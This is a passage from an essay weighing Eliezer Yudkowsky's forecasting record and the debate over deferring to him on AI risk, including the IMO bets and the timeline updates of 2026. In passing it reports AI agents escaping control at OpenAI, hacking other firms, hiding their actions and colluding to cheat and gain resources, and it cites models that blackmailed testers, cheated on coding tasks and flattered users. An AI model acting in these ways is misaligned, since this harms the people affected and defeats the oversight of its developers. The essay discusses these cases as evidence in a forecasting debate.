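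Yudkowsky had given this outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. The ratio of those probabilities measures how much the outcome favours Yudkowsky. It is 2, which Christiano had described in advance as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky. If every AI had fallen short, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, but Christiano thought it reasonable to update much less, since neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

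Yudkowsky and Christiano had both considered the result unlikely. A play-money market stood at 58% in early 2022 before a sceptical trader pushed it down to 40%, and one commenter under Christiano's post gave 30%. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's but less accurate than the market's or the commenter's.

It is less clear how much the result bears on their larger dispute. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a sudden advance there would not show that progress is jumpy in crowded fields. This last point seems right, and it limits what Yudkowsky can claim from the win.

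Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further, arguing that the 2025 problems gave the new systems little chance to show anything new. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, gave scores of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved and 50 to the remaining one, a score he had given only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in a comparable American contest. The new systems' reliability did impress Epoch AI, because they produced five proofs without a logical gap and with only one submission allowed.

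That assessment compares the winning systems with the models of spring 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts more than three years earlier, when a gold medal would have been a large advance, so the result can be informative about their forecasts even if we can learn little from it about progress during 2025. Luck did matter, but Christiano had raised his probability of gold because he foresaw that four contests would give an AI four chances at an easy set.

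He thought an AI was less likely to solve "the single hardest problem" at any of the four Olympiads, giving that a 4% chance. He specified in advance that the hardest problem would normally be problem 6. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof effort solved four problems, including problem 6, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. This didn't meet the test, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's exception problem 3 counted instead. DeepMind's systems didn't solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it. No AI had met the test in 2022 or 2023 either, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen. This doesn't favor him over Yudkowsky,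 who gave no rival number.

### When, and how likely

Statements about doom often combine two probabilities:

P(doom by a date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(doom, given superintelligence)

Yudkowsky's public statements since 2017 mostly suggest that he is almost certain of the second term on the right but has little idea about the first.

Yudkowsky has said little about dates. The 2017 comment conveyed a feeling about 2030, and in 2021 he conceded only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. The clearest later statement is in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that he co-wrote for MIRI. In it, he and his co-writers say they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This agrees with what he implied in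 2021 and is far looser than the 2005 to 2020 range he gave when he was young. It would also be very hard to prove wrong, because they would be only moderately surprised if no such AI existed in 2045.

Yudkowsky is much more definite about the danger itself than about dates. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter, but no date. His 2022 announcement of "death with dignity" likewise concerned humanity's failure to solve alignment rather than the timing.

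*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, claims that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The critical essay *counting arguments and ai* quotes the book's central sentence, which makes this claim, in full. The claim is conditional, so it doesn't predict that anyone will build such a system, and it sets no deadline. It will go untested if governments ban building one or if researchers first find a very different method.

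Soares has been willing to combine the two probabilities. He told a podcast in October 2026 that he saw a "more than 50%" chance "that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). If he puts doom given superintelligence at 95%, he must give superintelligence by 2036 at least a 53% chance. He has acted on his pessimism by paying nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, which has probably cost him more than $100 if he is wrong. This forecast is Soares's own and is not part of Yudkowsky's record.

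On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recalled that AI agents had begun to automate programming tasks that take hours, and that Anthropic had found its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. It said agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. It also described swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Soares was more hopeful about the July incident, in which Gioino counts about 700 OpenAI agents attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought people had now seen some of what he had been warning about, apparently without permanent harm. He also said that a real escaped AI would probably move faster than the one in the book's fictional scenario.

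These events support the book's warning that AI systems will do dangerous things their makers never intended. They can't confirm a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because the book doesn't make one.

### Whether any evidence could count against him

Ten months before that review, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, had accused Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* of holding a theory that nobody could test. They asked for predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and did not demand an existing superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky had not foreseen language models or how easily they could be made to behave in a friendly way, and had then declared his theory compatible with both.

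Yudkowsky and Soares had cited evidence in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users after an update, or, in the case of xAI's Grok, praised Hitler. They said this was what one would expect if training gives AIs "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that every behaviour on the list was rare and recognisably human. They also objected to the argument that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because developers trained it to act friendly. By that reasoning, they wrote, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

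S.K., a writer on the forum LessWrong, answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. argued that some of the behaviour did look alien, such as the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed and urged its users to spread. S.K. attributed the lack of murderous plots to the fact that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that human drives would be little comfort anyway, since ordinary Germans had come to support the Nazis.

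The point about motive is a reasonable defence of the theory, but accepting it means accepting much of the complaint. If an AI will hide its aims until it can win, its good behaviour before then is weak evidence of those aims, and the decisive test comes too late to be useful. The remark about human drives has a similar weakness, because it leaves the conclusion in place without the claim that the drives are alien, which was the part researchers could have tested on current systems.

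Barnett and colleagues also made a testable claim. They argued that developers make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, and they cited the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The break-ins of summer 2026 count against a simple version of that view, particularly because many of the agents tried to hide what they had done. The break-ins give Yudkowsky some support, but they would give him more if he had said beforehand how often he expected such incidents by 2026 and what rate would have made him less worried.

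He and Christiano had tried to find tests of this kind. Christiano wrote that they looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano too could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". In the comments Yudkowsky named some developments that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own. One was the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Another was a developer spending $10 trillion on training a single model, though Christiano didn't expect that before the main danger either. Economic growth that fast before superintelligence, with people still in charge, would count against Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff. Ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence for it, because both men's views allow for years of ordinary growth.

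## The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky, and how much he influences others

Deference means moving one's own credence towards another person's because that person holds it, apart from their arguments. Someone who becomes more pessimistic because Yudkowsky is pessimistic is deferring to him, but someone who is persuaded by his reasoning is not. Garfinkel wrote his 2022 post mainly because he thought a lot of people had recently become more pessimistic out of deference to Yudkowsky.

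### "Death with Dignity"

In his post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable and that people should instead help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, log2(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of survival. Doubling the odds adds one bit, so raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from a third to a half. With this measure, people could go on working without pretending they were likely to win. He recalled that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed nearer 50%, and said he was now trying a little less hard.

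Because of the date, some readers hoped he was joking. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed a later clarification that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea of doom. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another writer took the gloomy premise as given and objected only to the mindset, calling it "demotivating and depressing".

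Garfinkel saw this reaction as evidence of deference, because the post contained no substantial new argument and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. That is suggestive, but Yudkowsky had already written much the same thing, also in terms of dignity, in a widely read discussion in November 2021. If his authority alone had moved people, they should have reacted as strongly then, so the post's stark presentation probably mattered too.

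### Garfinkel's thesis

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk should give Yudkowsky's view no more weight than that of any other smart person who has studied the subject at length. The wording Garfinkel's critics quoted was looser, covering anyone who "seems smart" and had given the subject "a reasonable amount of time". That would put Yudkowsky level with many well-read amateurs. Garfinkel later compared Yudkowsky with established alignment researchers.

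Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percentage terms. He worried that exaggerated estimates would distort people's priorities, make them anxious and give the community a reputation for being cultish. He thought the average view of smart people who had studied the risk might be a better guide, though people who choose to study it may be inclined to overestimate it.

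Garfinkel defended his cherry-picking by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. He later explained that, some years before writing the post, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic, confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. For the post, he used the cases that came to mind first. Such a list can show that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes, but not that he made more of them than other researchers, because Garfinkel didn't compile similar lists for them.

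Besides the forecasts about nanotechnology, his own team's AI and a sudden takeoff, Garfinkel gave two examples of arguments he thought Yudkowsky had overrated. One was the early case for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalls that he put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had gaps too large to justify that. They often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, which would let one AI gain a decisive advantage, and their other steps depended on it. Many researchers later stopped finding the case for a sudden takeoff compelling.

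Garfinkel's other example was Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks the conditions can lose money for nothing. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and keep it trading in a circle indefinitely. Yudkowsky opened a 2016 introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had objected that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so the theorem alone is little help in predicting how an AI will act. Garfinkel found this convincing, but after comments from Shah and Oliver Habryka he recognised a more favourable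 reading of Yudkowsky's argument and said he might drop the example.

These examples do little to help the people Garfinkel was addressing. A reader has to judge an argument to see that Yudkowsky overrated it, and a reader who can do that has less need to defer to anyone. The failed forecasts are more helpful because a layperson can check them.

A few weeks before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 had complained that Yudkowsky boasted of a forecasting record he didn't have. To count as a record, forecasts must be registered in advance, be clear enough that everyone agrees on the outcome, include probabilities, and be numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores public predictions, for slowly arriving at views he had held years earlier, but he hadn't posted forecasts there to compare with theirs. The complaint about boasting is fair. But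 as a commenter pointed out, few people in the community have a significant record by this standard, so the lack of one is no reason to rank Yudkowsky below his colleagues. Jotto999 accepted that Garfinkel's list wasn't a forecasting record either.

### Ngo and Shah on what deference is for

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, downvoted Garfinkel's post. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and that some people give his views too much weight. But he regarded a mixed record as "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and thought most people with cleaner records had simply made no big claims. He also thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so originality matters much more than calibration.

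Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky might be an unusually innovative thinker, but that this wouldn't mean his credences deserved unusual weight. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Ngo also doubted that people could compare calibration fairly. Some researchers state their inside view, the judgement they reach from the arguments before allowing for what others think, while others state a figure they have already adjusted towards their colleagues' opinions. The second group will look more sober, but if everyone defers to them, people end up deferring to one another and hardly anyone contributes a fresh judgement. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing Yudkowsky's 99% with someone else's 10%. The 99% could still be wrong, but to discount it, a reader has to guess how far Yudkowsky would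 adjust it himself.

Shah thought Ngo's view suited researchers looking for ideas better than people who had to make decisions. He gave the example of a funder choosing between AI safety and work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone has lasting value only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so its value is proportional to the probability that AI doesn't. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at about 99.99%, which would cut that value 10,000-fold. Shah's own estimate of under 50% cut it by less than half. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still cut the value twentyfold.

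Ngo answered with a calculation about funding an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health and project management, another of Shah's examples. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90% and every other researcher gives them 10%. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as just another researcher arrives at about 0.1. One who halves his figure to correct for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the weight, gets

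0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The estimate only doubles, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment research. Shah called this a "crazy way" to work out cost-effectiveness, because by the same reasoning no charitable project could be more than about ten times better than another if its critics gave it even a 10% chance of being right.

Shah's objection is correct, because Ngo left out how much the organisation would achieve if Yudkowsky were right. But Shah's 10,000-fold figure applies only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate outright. If a funder gives weight *w* to 99.99% and the rest to 50%, the chance of avoiding doom is

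*w* × 0.0001 + (1 − *w*) × 0.5

At *w* = 0.3 this is 35%, so pandemic work keeps 70% of the value it has at *w* = 0. Even at *w* = 0.9 it keeps 10%. Yudkowsky's extreme credence therefore makes little difference to funders who consult several people, but an enormous difference to those who follow him almost completely. Shah thought Garfinkel had in mind readers who gave Yudkowsky's actual views a lot of weight.

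Ngo later explained that people should work out what to do under each coherent worldview, instead of averaging credences, and then find a compromise that follows each worldview on the matters most important under it. Yudkowsky's worldview might then shape what promising new researchers read without changing the pandemic budget. Ngo gave that worldview a credence of 15% or 20%. Shah found the method reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to set the weights, and that cutting a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources. He also doubted that coherence helps much in choosing which expert to follow, because most experts are coherent and some well-constructed worldviews are wrong.

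Another commenter took a position between Ngo's and Garfinkel's. They wrote that Yudkowsky was probably the best person to listen to on AGI from about 2004 to 2014, except perhaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and was still among the ten best afterwards. But they considered him overconfident, so they thought people should move towards "we're probably doomed" without going as far as 99%. This advice keeps the most convincing part of Ngo's reply, and someone with no expertise could follow it.

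### What Garfinkel conceded, and Christiano's response

Garfinkel admitted in reflections posted after the discussion that he hadn't properly supported his central claim. Yudkowsky had thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel believed the bad forecasts at least cancelled these advantages, but he had done little to weigh the two. He said he should either have defended the claim or presented the post only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

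Garfinkel still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Some critics had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. He replied that very few young people decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years on the work.

Garfinkel also denied that being early makes someone reliable. The first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have arrived early by believing more than the evidence then supported. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, had publicly dismissed AI risk, changed his mind and written about what he had got wrong, which is at least some evidence of open-mindedness. Garfinkel granted that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, all else being equal, so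 his disagreement with Ngo is largely about how much a poor forecasting record should count against a pioneer.

Paul Christiano addressed the arguments themselves in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which both Garfinkel and Ngo recommended. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that they could arrive soon without clear warning, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone recognised the danger. But he thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment from weaker systems before facing one that could take over, and he objected that Yudkowsky's confidence went well beyond his arguments. Ngo thought the points of agreement reflected well on Yudkowsky's record, since many other alignment researchers would accept them too. They do show that Yudkowsky had persuaded informed people of his general view,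 even though they disagreed with him about the odds.

### Whom people follow on timelines

In October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the worry that everything the community believed about timelines came from the same ten people or so. If people treat each other's opinions as independent, a few guesses can look like a consensus. One commenter admitted to mostly deferring to Yudkowsky about unfriendly AI in 2014 and 2015, after noticing "how much smarter he was than me on these things".

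The post launched a survey that 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. Respondents named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could name themselves. Two answers came up at least twice as often as any other: Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model was then the best known, and the respondent's own inside view. Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano and Karnofsky formed a middle group, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left these groups intact.

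So Yudkowsky was one influence among several, at least for these respondents, who had volunteered and may not resemble the wider community or the people who make decisions. The survey also missed indirect deference. For example, a respondent might defer to Kokotajlo, who had learned from Yudkowsky. Respondents had probably borrowed a good deal of what they called their "inside view", since people like to say they have one. One respondent later suspected that theirs owed much to Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, which had "trickled down" through the people around them.

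The larger limitation is that the survey covered dates but not danger. Yudkowsky had refused to name years, so it is surprising that he ranked as high as he did. He is far more definite that superintelligence would kill everyone, and someone could defer to Cotra on dates and to him on the probability of doom. Garfinkel was worried about the second kind of deference, which the survey can't measure.

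His audience has since grown well beyond two forums. Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Praise from such different people shows his reach, but not how many readers adopted his credence or whether his arguments persuaded them.

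### Why forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026

Many forecasters moved their dates in 2026, and their reasons are another place to look for Yudkowsky's influence. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half as he had thought. He also lowered the task length he considered necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence from revenue and from how much AI was speeding up programmers, but the dates hardly changed.

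A much larger shift followed a METR report on Anthropic that November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

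All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Christiano also changed his view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

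Christiano has thus moved towards Yudkowsky on speed, but the forecasters attributed their changes to measurements and new systems, not to Yudkowsky's opinion. Their stated reasons suggest that new evidence, rather than his example, prompted the changes of 2026. He may still have influenced them earlier, since he helped persuade many people to study the subject.

The new evidence also led people to defer to METR, because outsiders can't repeat its work inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked why people had needed "three people from METR" before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. He thought many were making changes they should have made months before, though he put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had first endorsed METR's findings and then decided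 that people were reading too much into them. He argued that faster AI research at one company doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. He also suspected that more computing power for experiments explained part of the acceleration. His first point is especially strong, because people with long timelines had mostly doubted the step from faster AI research to surpassing experts elsewhere, and METR hadn't studied it.

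The measurements may also become less useful. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that public models' AI research abilities were getting harder to measure. If that happens, forecasters will have to rely more on judgement, and everyone else will have to rely more on forecasters.

### How the alternatives to Yudkowsky have done

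Anyone who stops deferring to Yudkowsky will probably defer to somebody else. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd also rates the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

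Some of the misses were very large. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it had reached 94% by September.

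These results count against Jotto999's suggestion that good general forecasters could study AI and expect to do about as well as specialists, since the superforecasters had the proven records and did worst. The results also weaken the case for relying on an average of respectable opinion, at least about speed. But the misses aren't independent, because AI progress accelerated after 2024 and anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return got many questions wrong at once. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress will make people who always expect fast progress look better at forecasting than they are, and a slowdown would have done the same for the sceptics.

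Yudkowsky published no comparable figures, so nobody can place him in Todd's ranking. Todd's comparison also did not test anyone's estimate of the danger. Company leaders judged the pace of AI better than the superforecasters did, but that is no reason to trust them on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.
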